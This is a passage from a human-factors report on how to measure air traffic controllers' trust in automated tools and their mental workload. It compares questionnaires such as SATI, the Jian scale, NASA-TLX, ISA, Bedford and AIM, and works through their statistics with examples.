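Still, the decisions to adopt a tool and to use it overlap. A missed head-on conflict could end controllers' trust in a tool they had used for years, so they can reopen the decision to adopt it at any time. Controllers also differ in what they mean by "trust". The former British controllers equated using equipment with trusting it, but a UK controller in the later study used a tool every day without fully trusting it. The most plausible reading is that controllers have some degree of expectation that a tool will work well in each type of situation, and act on its output when that expectation is high enough. They disagree about whether to call the expectation trust or confidence. Researchers would call it trust, while most of the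 FRAP5 controllers kept that word for something closer to the decision to rely on the tool.

### Trust in colleagues and institutions

Controllers seem to be more forgiving of people than of tools. The former British controllers said that trust in a colleague starts from the colleague's known training and experience, and grows as the two work together. It depends on integrity and motives as well as ability, and one mistake doesn't necessarily destroy it. Their confidence in pilots varied with the pilot's command of English and the airline's home country.

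Procter and Rouncefield saw controllers adjust their working methods to the colleague beside them. They left more agreements unspoken and took more shortcuts with experienced, familiar colleagues, but worked more formally and made their intentions explicit with newly qualified ones. They still had some trust in newcomers because they trusted the training and assessment that had qualified them. Procter and Rouncefield call this trust in training and assessment "institutional trust", and treat it as part of a "trust architecture" that also includes trust in colleagues and in tools.

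Controllers have no experience with a new tool, so their first opinion of it probably depends heavily on the organisation that introduces it. Kelly warns that mistrust of managers and developers always endangers trust in the system, and recommends that controllers train other controllers to use it. The new centre at Rome involved 20% of its controllers in developing its system, partly so that they would pass on a feeling of ownership to the rest. Two centres with identical software could therefore have different trust scores because the managers at one have a better reputation.

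### Translation and the 0–100% line

The distinction between trust and confidence may be lost in translation. Goillau and colleagues point out that some European languages do not separate the two, and question whether the French word *confiance* corresponds to trust. If a French translation of version 0.3 used *confiance* both in the yes-or-no question and on the percentage line, controllers would be answering the same question twice, in different formats.

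The FRAP5 controllers were Scandinavian and German and filled in an English form, so many of them were distinguishing between two words in a foreign language. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the former British controllers made the same distinction. But "confidence" is ambiguous even in English, because it can refer to the tool or to oneself. Kelly notes that trust in the tool falls when the system makes errors, while self-confidence falls after experiences such as a near miss.

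For a project that measures trust on a line from 0 to 100%, the most immediate problem is that very different marks can give the same average. Twenty controllers average 40% if they all mark 40%, but also if twelve mark 0 and eight mark 100%. Yes-or-no trust would produce the second pattern, which can be seen only in the individual marks.

A threshold adds another difficulty. Suppose engineers improve a conflict detector, and each of three controllers uses it only when their confidence is at least 60%.

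| Controller | Mark before | Mark after | Used it before? | Uses it after? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clara | 30% | 55% | No | No |
| David | 55% | 65% | No | Yes |
| Eva | 70% | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Average | 52% | 72% | | |

The average rises by 20 points, but only David changes what he does, and his mark rises the least. In practice, the threshold would also differ between controllers and situations, and Eva's single mark would not show whether she still ignores the tool in some types of traffic.

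Moray suggested that controllers should also rate their general ability to trust at the start of each day, so that a project could compare their later ratings with it. This would help with people who rate everything low, but it would not reveal their thresholds. The paired questions in version 0.3 could, at least roughly, because with enough controllers a project could see how much confidence people report when they begin to answer "yes" to trust. The project would have to ask about each tool separately, and preferably about each type of traffic. Version 0.3 asks the yes-or-no question only about the simulated system as a whole.

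## How good are trust questionnaires as measuring instruments?

Even if controllers agreed on what trust means, nobody could check a trust score against their trust directly, so psychologists judge a questionnaire by indirect evidence, such as whether people answer its items consistently and whether its scores change when trust is expected to change. Very little of this evidence comes from air traffic controllers. The good results for the best-tested questionnaires come from people recruited online, and few researchers have tested the questionnaires that controllers fill in.

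### Four standards

Internal consistency is the extent to which people who give high answers to one item also give high answers to the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, it is roughly

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha is 1 if the items are perfectly correlated and 0 if they are uncorrelated, and many researchers want at least 0.7. It rises with both the number of items and the correlation between them. An average correlation of 0.5 gives an alpha of 0.75 for three items and 0.92 for twelve. A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure trust, since answers to twelve questions about the display's colours might be just as strongly correlated.

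A trust questionnaire is stable if the same people give a tool similar scores on two occasions when nothing relevant has changed in between. Stability is hard to test for trust because another day of using the tool is a good reason to trust it more or less.

Construct validity means that the questionnaire measures trust and not something similar. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from an EU-funded aviation project, divides this into sensitivity and selectivity. A sensitive measure changes when the state it measures changes, and a selective one doesn't change for other reasons. If the low marks at FRAP5 were meant to rate MTCD itself, they were not selective, because a week of simulator faults had probably lowered them.

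Researchers also check whether scores correlate with related measures as theory predicts, but for trust the prediction can be unclear. Goillau and colleagues expected controllers with a good grasp of what the traffic is doing (situation awareness) to trust their system more. Moray replied that trust could also reduce situation awareness, because controllers who trust a tool check it less often. Either a positive or a negative correlation would therefore fit the theory.

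A trust questionnaire has predictive validity if its scores predict something else, such as whether controllers will use the tool. The amount of traffic handled is a doubtful outcome to check the scores against. One FRAP5 controller pointed out that skilled controllers compensate for poor automation, so an unreliable system can still produce good results.

There is little evidence for SATI on any of the four. Goillau and colleagues give no figures for consistency or stability, and their evidence of construct validity is mostly the opinion of two former controllers. A low alpha would not necessarily count against SATI, though. Anna and Ben, the imaginary controllers who reached the same average with nearly opposite answers, would lower alpha, but a designer needs their separate answers. SATI's items look more like a list of reasons for trusting a tool than repeated measurements of one attitude.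 If so, averaging them is hard to justify.

### A scale made from words

The most widely used questionnaire for measuring trust in automation has twelve statements. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues described how they developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and a journal version followed in 2000. They wanted to start from what people understand by the word "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires reflected their authors' theories of it.

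Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which of 138 words were related to trust and wrote their own descriptions of it, which produced a list of 96 words. Another 120 students then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some did this for trust in people, some for trust in automated systems and some for trust in general. Finally, 30 students rated the similarity of 30 of the words in all 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky". The researchers used a statistical method called cluster analysis to group the words by similarity, and based each statement in the questionnaire on one group.

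Users rate the statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, the user is suspicious of it, the user is wary of it, and its actions will do harm. The other seven are positive and cover confidence in the system, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. To calculate a score, researchers reverse the negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

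The evidence behind the statements is thinner than the total of 157 students suggests. Only ten of the 30 students in the last step were thinking of automated systems, so the groups of words come from those ten students' judgements. None of them was rating a system they had used. Some of the groups are also odd. "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that includes honesty, friendship and love, but a controller who reads the statement will probably think of breakdowns and missed conflicts.

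Jian and colleagues called their trust questionnaire a proposed scale that still needed validation. They suggested testing it by making a system gradually worse and checking whether people relied on the system less and gave it lower ratings. George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), which reviews questionnaires used in research on people and robots, found that the scale met 46% of its guidelines for good development. Among other things, the scale lacked a definition of trust, and too few people had taken part in its development for the number of items.

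### Wording, order and distrust

SATI's developers chose not to use this scale partly because they feared that its emotional language would influence people negatively, but its bias seems to be positive. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested the original form and reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that it is skewed towards positive ratings.

One way this could happen is through the scoring. Suppose a controller has a fairly low opinion of a conflict detector and gives all seven positive statements a 3. The controller marks 4 for "wary" and "suspicious", but finds it absurd to call software deceptive, underhanded or harmful and gives each of these a 1. After reversal, the three 1s become 7s, and the average is 4.2, which is above the midpoint of 4 even though the controller rated every positive statement below it. The order may matter too, because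 everyone answers the five negative statements first. Shuffling the statements would spread any order effect across all of them, but would not remove the effect of wording.

Researchers also disagree about whether one score can measure both trust and distrust. Jian and colleagues concluded that the two are opposite ends of one scale because they had a correlation of −0.95 in the word ratings for automated systems. But this correlation shows only that people see the words as opposites, and someone can still have reasons both to trust and to distrust the same tool.

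Later tests of the questionnaire favour two dimensions. In *To trust or distrust AI*, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then filled it in. Their answers split into trust and distrust rather than fitting a single dimension. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found a similar split, with the "wary" item belonging partly to both dimensions. It also suggested that the split might be an artefact, because people may answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. It concluded that the twelve items are consistent enough to be averaged, while *To trust or distrust AI* argues for treating trust and distrust as separate.

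For controllers, it seems safer to report trust and distrust scores separately, because wariness is part of the job. A controller trained never to rely on one tool alone could honestly give 6 out of 7 to both "reliable" and "wary". Reversing the "wary" score turns it into a 2, so the two items average 4, the same as for a controller with no opinion.

Similar problems arise when comparing questionnaires. Razin and Feigh (2024) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, and found that the questionnaires largely share a structure even when they name their parts differently. They also mapped the terms of one questionnaire onto another, so a reader can see that "competence" on one form may correspond to "reliability" on another. The mapping doesn't provide a way to convert a SATI score into a score on the Jian scale.

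### Eight statements for controllers

Mercer, Hunt and Martin (2014), in *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment*, reported two simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center in which retired controllers filled in shortened versions of the Jian scale. The researchers thought the original would suit neither the technology nor the people. For the first simulation, they kept seven statements and added one about feeling comfortable with the automation. The seven covered whether the automation was safe, reliable and trustworthy, and whether controllers were confident in it, found it suspicious or harmful, or were wary of it. The second simulation used eight of the original twelve statements.

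The detailed figures for the first simulation are in Hunt's (2013) master's thesis, *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*. Controllers had to deliver aircraft on time to a point north-west of Atlanta, using tools that predicted delays and suggested speeds. The researchers varied the errors in the wind forecasts and in the assumed performance of the aircraft. Controllers rated the automation after each 55-minute run. Alpha was 0.923 and would have been higher without the added statement about comfort.

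This alpha comes from only three people, who each filled in the form after up to twelve runs. A fourth controller was the only one to give up on the speed advisory, after the second run, and Hunt excluded this person's data from every analysis. That is a serious gap in a test of a trust scale.

The ratings changed little across levels of error. Only ratings of the positive statements shifted clearly, and only in a condition with large wind errors and modest performance errors. Hunt took this stability as a sign that the scale measures an underlying attitude, and suggested that the errors didn't affect trust much because such experienced controllers coped with them so well. But the ratings would also have been stable if the scale had failed to detect changes in trust.

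Mercer and colleagues wanted a measure that would not react strongly to temporary errors such as a bad wind forecast, whereas Jian and colleagues had proposed testing whether ratings fall as the system gets worse. A measure could meet both aims if it reacted little to passing errors but fell during a lasting decline, but the simulation included no lasting decline. Hunt's statistics also seem to overstate the number of independent observations. The figures for the negative statements are consistent with a sample of nine, which would result from treating three controllers' answers to three statements as if they came from nine people.

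Hunt recommended a larger sample, more current conditions and a fuller analysis of the scale's structure. Those steps matter for any adaptation because, as *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns, altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it.

### Three statements or one

The Jian scale's twelve statements are too many for a controller to answer several times a day, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cut them to three. The resulting Short Trust in Automation Scale asks whether users are confident in the system, find it reliable and can trust it. In the first two of four online studies in the United States, 540 people read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an app for medical diagnosis, that performed well or badly or treated users fairly or unfairly. The researchers used their answers to pick the three strongest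 statements. They then tested the short and full scales on separate groups among 362 new participants.

Better systems scored higher on both versions, and scores on both predicted whether people said they would follow the system's advice. Alpha was 0.97 for the short scale and 0.95 for the full one. By the formula above, the short scale's alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between its three statements, so they are nearly the same question. Repeating a question protects against a mistaken answer, but it gives a designer little idea of what to fix.

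The researchers chose the statements partly by how well they predicted people's intentions. They tested the result fairly, on new participants, but choosing statements this way still skews the scale towards willingness to rely on a system. Participants also rated a paragraph of text instead of using a system, and the researchers acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend.

A single rating of overall trust, like SATI's line from 0 to 100%, is even shorter. Lee and Moray used one in their studies of industrial control. Controllers can repeat it after every run. But researchers cannot calculate alpha for one item, so the only direct way to check its consistency is to ask again, and then they cannot tell a careless mark from a real change in trust.

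Madsen and Gregor's scale, the starting point for SATI, is much longer, with 25 statements. SATI's developers accepted Madsen and Gregor's claim that the scale was valid and reliable, but quoted no figures.

| Questionnaire | Items | Where the items came from | Who supplied the evidence | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rating | 1 | One question about overall trust | Differs by study | Not applicable |
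| SATI, early versions | 7 dimensions, plus overall ratings | Madsen and Gregor's list of concepts | 24 controllers in two trials | None reported |
| Madsen and Gregor's scale | 25 | Earlier theories, reduced to five concepts | Madsen and Gregor's own tests | None quoted by Goillau and colleagues |
| Jian scale | 12 | Students' judgements of words | Online participants | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| NASA version, first simulation | 8 | Seven Jian statements and a new one | Three retired controllers | 0.92 |
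| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 | The strongest Jian statements | Online participants | 0.97 |

None of the alphas for the Jian scale and its short form comes from controllers, and none of them measures how stable scores are over time. A trial with controllers could sensibly use the short form after each run to track changes in trust, and SATI's separate items at the end of the day to suggest reasons for those changes. The project would still have to check that both work with its own controllers.

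### Four controllers or eight

Even a well-tested questionnaire gives an uncertain average when few people answer it. Suppose four controllers rate a conflict detector with the six-item SATI, and their scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3.5, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread, is 1.29. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of controllers gives the standard error, 0.65. With four people, a 95% confidence interval for the average of all the controllers who could have taken part extends 3.18 standard errors, or 2.05 points, to either side of 3.5. It runs from 1.45 to 5.55, which is more than two-thirds of the scale from 0 to 6.

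The next table keeps the same mixture of scores and adds controllers, so that with eight there are two at each score.

| Controllers | Average | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.65 | 3.18 | 1.45 to 5.55 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 0.42 | 2.36 | 2.50 to 4.50 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 0.26 | 2.09 | 2.96 to 4.04 |
| 80 | 3.5 | 0.13 | 1.99 | 3.25 to 3.75 |

With eight controllers, the interval still includes both a fairly poor score and a fairly good one. Estimating the average to within a quarter of a point would take about 80 controllers, and a country may not be able to spare that many for a trial. Asking the same four people after ten runs doesn't help much, because it gives a better estimate of their opinions but little information about anyone else's.

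Comparing two tools with the same controllers is more efficient. Suppose the four try an improved detector and their scores become 3, 3, 5 and 6. Three scores have gone up by a point and one hasn't changed, so the average gain is 0.75. The interval for the gain runs from −0.05 to 1.55, which is much narrower than before but still just includes zero. If eight controllers showed the same pattern, the interval would run from 0.36 to 1.14, and the project could be fairly confident of an improvement.

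These calculations assume that the participants are a random sample and answer independently. Neither is likely if they are volunteers from one centre who discuss the tool with each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A precise average would still be hard to interpret, because SATI has no published norms. Norms are results from a large reference group, which psychologists use to judge, for example, whether an IQ score is unusual. Without them, researchers can't look up whether an average of 3.5 is low for a conflict detector in its first week. The best substitute is to have the same controllers rate their current system on the same form.

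### Ratings from a simulator

The simulator may be partly responsible for a low trust score. Rating each tool separately, as SATI's later versions do, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since controllers can't always tell whether a late warning comes from a fault in the detector or in the simulator feeding it data. A project could also ask about a familiar function that works well at the controllers' home centre. If trust in that function is low too, the simulator is more likely to be the cause. Goillau and colleagues add that controllers rotate between positions during a simulation, so a form needs to record which position each controller was working. A planner and an executive may have experienced quite different aspects of the same tool.

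The lack of danger in a simulation could push scores the other way. Goillau and colleagues compare a simulation to a play, which absorbs its audience only if it is done well. Controllers who never forget that the aircraft are virtual may tolerate faults in a tool that they would refuse to rely on if lives were at stake.

Moray found that military fighter controllers worked the same way in the simulator as with real aircraft, which is evidence against this. The finding deserves some weight because it comes from professionals in both settings rather than guesses about how people would react. But Goillau and colleagues give no details of the tasks or the number of controllers, and simulated practice may be more routine in military fighter control. Moray also compared working methods, not trust ratings, so researchers would still have to collect ratings of the same tool from the same controllers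 in both settings.

Short trials are a problem even if controllers take the simulator completely seriously. Suppose a tool fails once in 1,000 uses, and each controller uses it 100 times a day for three days. About 74% of the controllers won't see it fail during the trial, so their ratings can't be based on how it fails. In a working year of 200 days, at the same rate of use, each controller would see about 20 failures, so ratings given after a year would be based on a very different experience of the tool from ratings given on the third day.

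## How is a controller's mental workload measured?

A controller's workload can go from light to heavy in a few minutes, whereas trust in a tool can take months to settle. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to measure workload during the worst five minutes of a trial or over the whole run. In the cheapest methods, which need no sensors, either controllers rate their own workload or researchers infer it from controllers' performance and the amount of traffic they handle. The results often disagree, partly because controllers change how they work when they get busy.

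### A rating every few minutes

With Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), controllers rate their workload while they work. *A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change* (Low, 2004) reviews existing methods for EUROCONTROL and describes an ISA panel with five buttons, from 1 for very low workload to 5 for very high. Every two minutes, two lights flash for 30 seconds and the controller presses a button. This produces up to 30 ratings an hour, and researchers can match each one with the traffic at that moment. Some projects wait as long as five minutes between prompts.

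ISA interrupts the work very little. According to Low, answering the prompts had no significant effect on how controllers performed, and the ratings correlate with those from longer questionnaires. Missed prompts are a problem, though, because controllers are most likely to miss them when they are busiest. If a controller answers 27 prompts with a 3 and misses three during a rush when the right rating was 5, the recorded average is only slightly too low (3.0 instead of 3.2), but the recorded peak is 3 instead of 5.

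The ratings are also hard to compare between people. SafeTeam warns that they are valid only if everyone has the same idea of what a 1 and a 5 mean. Comparing each controller's own ratings with and without a tool is safer. Even then, ISA shows when workload rose but not what kind of work caused it.

### Six ratings and fifteen choices

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) gives more detail, but people usually fill it in after a run. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so the same traffic can produce a high workload for a trainee and a low one for an expert. They arrived at the index's six scales after collecting ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation.

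The person rates each scale from 0 to 100. They then see the scales in pairs and choose, for each pair, the one that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the person chooses it. The weighted score is

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Here is one controller's form after a busy run.

| Scale | What the controller judges | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
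| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Stress, irritation, insecurity | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | Success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning and so on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
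| Total | | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 / 15 = 64.7. Many projects skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average of the six ratings, which is 290 / 6 = 48.3. The weighted score is 16 points higher because this controller gave the most weight to the scales with the highest ratings. A project can use either version to compare two tools, but if it compares a weighted score from one trial with an unweighted score from another, it could report a large change in workload when nothing had changed.

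Hart and Staveland introduced the weights because people mean different things by workload. One person's rating may reflect time pressure and another's the effort they made. At first they used weights based on each person's general idea of workload. This made people's scores more alike, but not much better than a single overall rating at detecting changes in difficulty. Weights chosen for the particular task did better. Only six men were tested, on 13 laboratory tasks such as mental rotation and tracking a moving target, so the results provide little direct evidence about controllers.

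The performance scale is easy to misread because a low number means good performance. If the controller in the example had marked 70 to mean "quite good", the weighted score would have risen to 67.3 and the unweighted one to 55.0. In one comparison, people's ratings averaged seven points higher on a computer than on paper, so a project shouldn't switch formats between trials. The ratings were otherwise fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between two sessions four weeks apart.

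### How much capacity is left

The Bedford scale is about spare capacity, meaning how much attention a person has left for anything else. It comes from the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Bedford in England, where researchers developed it with test pilots by trial and error. Roscoe, in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*, sets it out as a decision tree with up to three questions:

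1. Was it possible to complete the task? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Was the workload tolerable? If not, the pilot chooses between 7 and 9.
3. Was the workload satisfactory without reduction? If not, the rating is between 4 and 6, and if so, between 1 and 3.

The pilot then uses short descriptions to choose the exact number. A 3 means the pilot has enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks, and a 5 means they can't give those tasks as much attention as they would like. An 8 means they have almost no spare capacity and have difficulty keeping up the effort. For a controller, an additional task might be working out whether a flight can take a shortcut.

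The steps between the numbers on the scale are not equal, so Roscoe advises caution with statistics and says that ratings from different pilots are not comparable. If one controller gives a 2 and another an 8, the average is 5, which describes a tolerable workload that neither controller reported. According to Kling, Papp and Rohács in *Integrating Human Factors in Real-Time Simulations*, HungaroControl, the Hungarian air traffic control provider, removed the numbers and colours from the scale so that controllers would have to read the statements instead of just picking a number.

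### Forty-six tasks

SHAPE also produced a workload questionnaire called Assessment of the Impact on Mental workload (AIM). Its developers wanted to know which mental activities a new tool makes easier or harder. They found that most existing methods couldn't identify these, and the one that could required too much time and expertise.

The full version lists 46 tasks that controllers do. For each task, controllers follow a decision tree and rate mental effort and difficulty on separate seven-point scales. They rate either the workload they have just experienced or how it compares with workload on their current system. Researchers average the ratings within nine groups of tasks, including planning, decision-making, memory and multitasking. A conflict detector might make planning easier but add to the work of directing attention, and the two effects could cancel out in an overall score. A short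 version has one item for each of the nine groups.

AIM also gives an indirect estimate of spare capacity. It is based on psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which people have partly separate capacities for different kinds of mental work. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same capacity. A controller can acknowledge a pilot's message aloud while keeping track of the traffic, but will find it harder to calculate one aircraft's change of altitude while picturing another's new heading. Controllers can't observe which capacities they are using, so the developers classified the 46 tasks themselves. If effort rises on tasks that compete strongly for the same capacities, researchers infer that spare capacity has fallen. This inference depends on the accuracy of both the theory and the classification.

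Three controllers, one French, one Belgian and one Austrian, tried out AIM at Brétigny in December 2002. Over three days there were nine runs of about an hour on two sectors, and each controller did both the planner's and the executive's job. The researchers varied three things:

- the amount of traffic, at 120% or 140% of a reference day
- the sector, with East thought to be harder than West
- the share of aircraft with datalink, which carries digital messages between controllers and pilots, at 50% or 95%

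The automated tools worked only for aircraft with datalink, so a larger share of these aircraft meant more automation. The controllers filled in the short version of AIM halfway through each run and the full version at the end. The full version took almost half an hour at first and 15 to 20 minutes later.

The researchers found 25 of the 36 differences they had predicted between ratings in heavy and light traffic, all four between the sectors, and 9 of 16 between more and less automation. Low concludes that AIM has fairly good validity, but these counts support that only weakly. All the comparisons come from the same three people, and many reuse the same ratings in different groupings. For automation, the researchers had predicted only that the ratings would differ, so a change in either direction counted as a success. The controllers filled in no other workload questionnaire for comparison,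 and AIM scores agreed much better with pupil size than with heart-rate variability.

The most useful finding was that, with more datalink, controllers rated work in the East sector as more difficult and work in the West sector as less difficult. The difficulty ratings for both sectors combined showed no significant change, so the overall result alone would have hidden both effects. The controllers had done only two training runs with the tools and felt this wasn't enough. The rise in East may therefore reflect the difficulty of learning a new system in a demanding sector, and it might disappear with practice.

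### Extra tasks, radio time and traffic counts

Researchers can also test spare capacity by giving controllers a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the controllers maintain their performance on the main task, slower or missed responses to the light suggest that they have less spare capacity. Researchers can instead ask controllers to maintain their performance on the secondary task, then measure whether the main task suffers. This second method is acceptable in a simulator but not with live traffic.

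An unfamiliar secondary task can disrupt the controller's work, and the result depends on how seriously the controller takes the task. According to multiple resource theory, a controller who is busy looking at the display may still respond quickly to a tone in a headset, and so seem to have more spare capacity than they do. Low judged secondary tasks unsuitable for AIM's purposes, partly because controllers do so many things at once that it is hard to say which is the main task.

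Some of these problems disappear if the secondary task is part of the job. In a simulation, a pilot could make a non-urgent request for a shortcut, and researchers could time the controller's reply. If a controller usually answers in 10 seconds but takes 45 when traffic is heavy, they probably have less spare capacity. But they may be right to deal with a conflict first, so a slow reply isn't necessarily a sign of poor performance.

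Kling and colleagues list slower reactions, errors and a busier radio frequency as signs of high workload. Radio time is easy to record. If a controller and pilots have 180 exchanges in an hour, each lasting eight seconds, they use the frequency for 24 minutes, or 40% of the time. Datalink makes radio time a misleading measure of workload. If digital messages replace half the exchanges, radio time falls to 20%, but the controller still has to decide on every instruction.

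Other measures describe the traffic. The simplest is the number of aircraft, but the work can grow faster than that number. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs that could conflict, and fifteen make 105, so 25% more aircraft means 59% more pairs. Controllers can dismiss most pairs at a glance, so researchers also look at how close together the aircraft are and how delicate the conflicts are.

Traffic counts measure the demands on a controller, but two controllers can experience the same demands very differently. Researchers still need the counts so that, if workload ratings fall after a new tool is introduced, they can check whether traffic was lighter.

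### Why the measures disagree

Controllers' performance can stay the same while their workload rises, because they adapt to heavy traffic. Low cites 1978 research by Sperandio, which found that controllers spent less time on each aircraft when traffic increased unexpectedly. They paid more attention to minor details when traffic was light.

This can end suddenly. As a simplified example, suppose every aircraft needs at least four seconds of a controller's attention each minute, and the controller gives each one more when there is time.

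| Aircraft | Seconds for each aircraft per minute | Total seconds | Seconds to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 14 | 4 | 56 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | None: 4 too few |

When traffic rises from 6 to 14 aircraft, the controller loses two-thirds of their spare time but can still give every aircraft the attention it needs, so a count of errors would show no change. With 16 aircraft, the controller can no longer attend to them all. A secondary task or an ISA rating could give a warning before then, so when workload ratings rise and performance stays the same, both measures may be correct.

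Ratings can also stay flat while traffic grows. Hart and Staveland point out that people can limit their workload by dropping tasks or lowering their standards. A busy controller might stop offering shortcuts and rely on standard instructions. The controller's rating and the safety record would stay the same, but flights would be longer. A project would notice this only if it also measured service quality.

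Measures can also disagree because of when controllers give their ratings. Hart and Staveland note that each moment's experience replaces the last, so a rating at the end of an hour can include only what the controller noticed and still remembers. Low describes such ratings as averaged out, which makes it hard to find what caused a period of intense work. A brief rush in a quiet hour may barely affect the rating, but a frightening two minutes might dominate the controller's memory of the whole run. An ISA average and a NASA-TLX score can therefore differ even if the controller answers both honestly.

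### One hour, several verdicts

To turn workload into a KPI, a project has to reduce many ratings to one number. Suppose a controller works the same hour of traffic without a new tool and then with it, and gives an ISA rating every five minutes.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Mean | 3.3 | 2.7 |
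| Peak | 4 | 5 |
| Share of ratings at 4 or above | 33% | 17% |
| Share of ratings at 5 | 0% | 17% |

The tool lowers the mean but raises the peak, so whether it counts as a success depends on which of the two a project reports. If the KPI is the share of time above a limit, the result depends on the limit, because the tool halves the time at 4 or above but also produces the only ratings of 5.

The peak seems more important for safety, because a controller could miss a conflict during ten minutes at 5. But the peak can depend on a single rating, so one accidental button press could change it. The mean is more stable and more relevant to how tired a controller will be after several hours. Reporting both would avoid most of the problem. The project should also set its limit before the trial, because anyone who has seen these ratings could choose a limit that favours the tool or counts against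 it.

Averaging across people hides peaks in the same way. If a medium-term conflict detector lowers the executive's rating from 4 to 3 and raises the planner's from 2 to 4, the sector's average rises from 3 to 3.5. The tool has moved work from the executive to the planner, as its designers intended, but the higher average makes the tool look like a failure. The average also doesn't show whether the planner can cope with the extra work.

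NASA-TLX usually gives one score per run, so a project can report the mean or the share of runs above a limit, but not the peak within a run. For the Bedford scale, the share of ratings at 7 or above makes more sense than a mean, because a rating of 7 or above means the controller found the workload intolerable. Projects can report radio time as a percentage of the hour or of the busiest five minutes. Some projects combine such figures with others in a composite index.

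### When workload is too low

Most workload KPIs treat a lower number as better, which makes more sense for a controller who is close to overload than for one who mainly monitors automation. Roscoe describes evidence that people do complex tasks best when they are moderately alert, and worse when they are under-aroused or over-aroused. A controller with too little to do may stop following the traffic closely. Researchers call this being "out of the loop", and SafeTeam links it to automation that does too much or is hard to understand.

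A resolution tool might handle every conflict for 50 minutes while the controller watches and gives ten ISA ratings of 1. If the tool then fails, the controller has to work out which conflicts it was about to solve and how, and might give two ratings of 5. The mean for the hour would be 1.7, which is better than the mean for either hour in the table above. A target range, such as 2 to 4, would at least flag both the long quiet period and the rush that followed.

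Monitoring automation can be demanding. Low cites studies in which automation replaced one kind of workload with another, because people had to watch the system and make sense of its decisions. In research by Endsley and Kiris, people who stayed involved at intermediate levels of automation performed better and had a lower workload than people using highly automated systems. So a project can't assume that more automation will reduce workload, or that controllers are relaxed when little is happening on their displays.

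Rating methods are weakest when workload is low. According to Roscoe, the Bedford scale probably lacks sensitivity at the low end, and ratings from pilots who are only monitoring are less useful. A rating of 1 on ISA could come from an attentive controller with capacity to spare or from one who has lost track of the traffic. NASA-TLX has no scale for boredom, and both controllers could honestly report low demand, little effort and no frustration.

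A questionnaire on situation awareness can help tell them apart. HungaroControl often uses the SHAPE questionnaire, in which controllers report, for example, whether anything surprised them during the run. But controllers who have lost track of the traffic may not know what they missed. In a simulator, researchers can make the tool fail without warning and time how long the controller takes to notice and take over.

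Workload also falls when a controller stops checking a tool's answers. If trust scores rise and workload falls after controllers get a new tool, the tool may be good, or they may be trusting it too much. Of the three imaginary controllers with the conflict detector, the trusting one would probably report the lowest workload, although the selective one made more correct decisions.

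## Can brain and body signals show overload and stress as they happen?

Sensors can record signals from a controller's brain and body continuously, without the prompts that workload ratings depend on. In simulations, software can use brain signals to distinguish easy traffic from hard traffic with moderate accuracy, provided researchers have just calibrated it on the same person. There is weaker evidence that signals can identify stress, and hardly any that they can show a controller's trust in a tool.

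### Four states that overlap

Workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance are hard to tell apart because they often change together. Stress is a reaction to things like threats, technical failures or loss of control. *A multimodal and signals fusion approach* (Borghini, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) contrasts stress with workload. High workload usually focuses attention and ends with the task, and people may experience it as a challenge. Stress can distract people, feels threatening and may outlast its cause. A controller with plenty of time for a complicated problem can have a high workload and little stress, while one working a monotonous shift alone can have a low workload and a lot of stress. Fatigue builds up with time spent on a task. Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events, such as a tool failing in a quiet hour.

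| Signal | What it records | Main use | Shortest useful window | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Workload, vigilance, fatigue | About 2 seconds | Talking, blinking, movement |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, usually on the fingers | Stress and general arousal | About 5 seconds | Heat, any kind of excitement |
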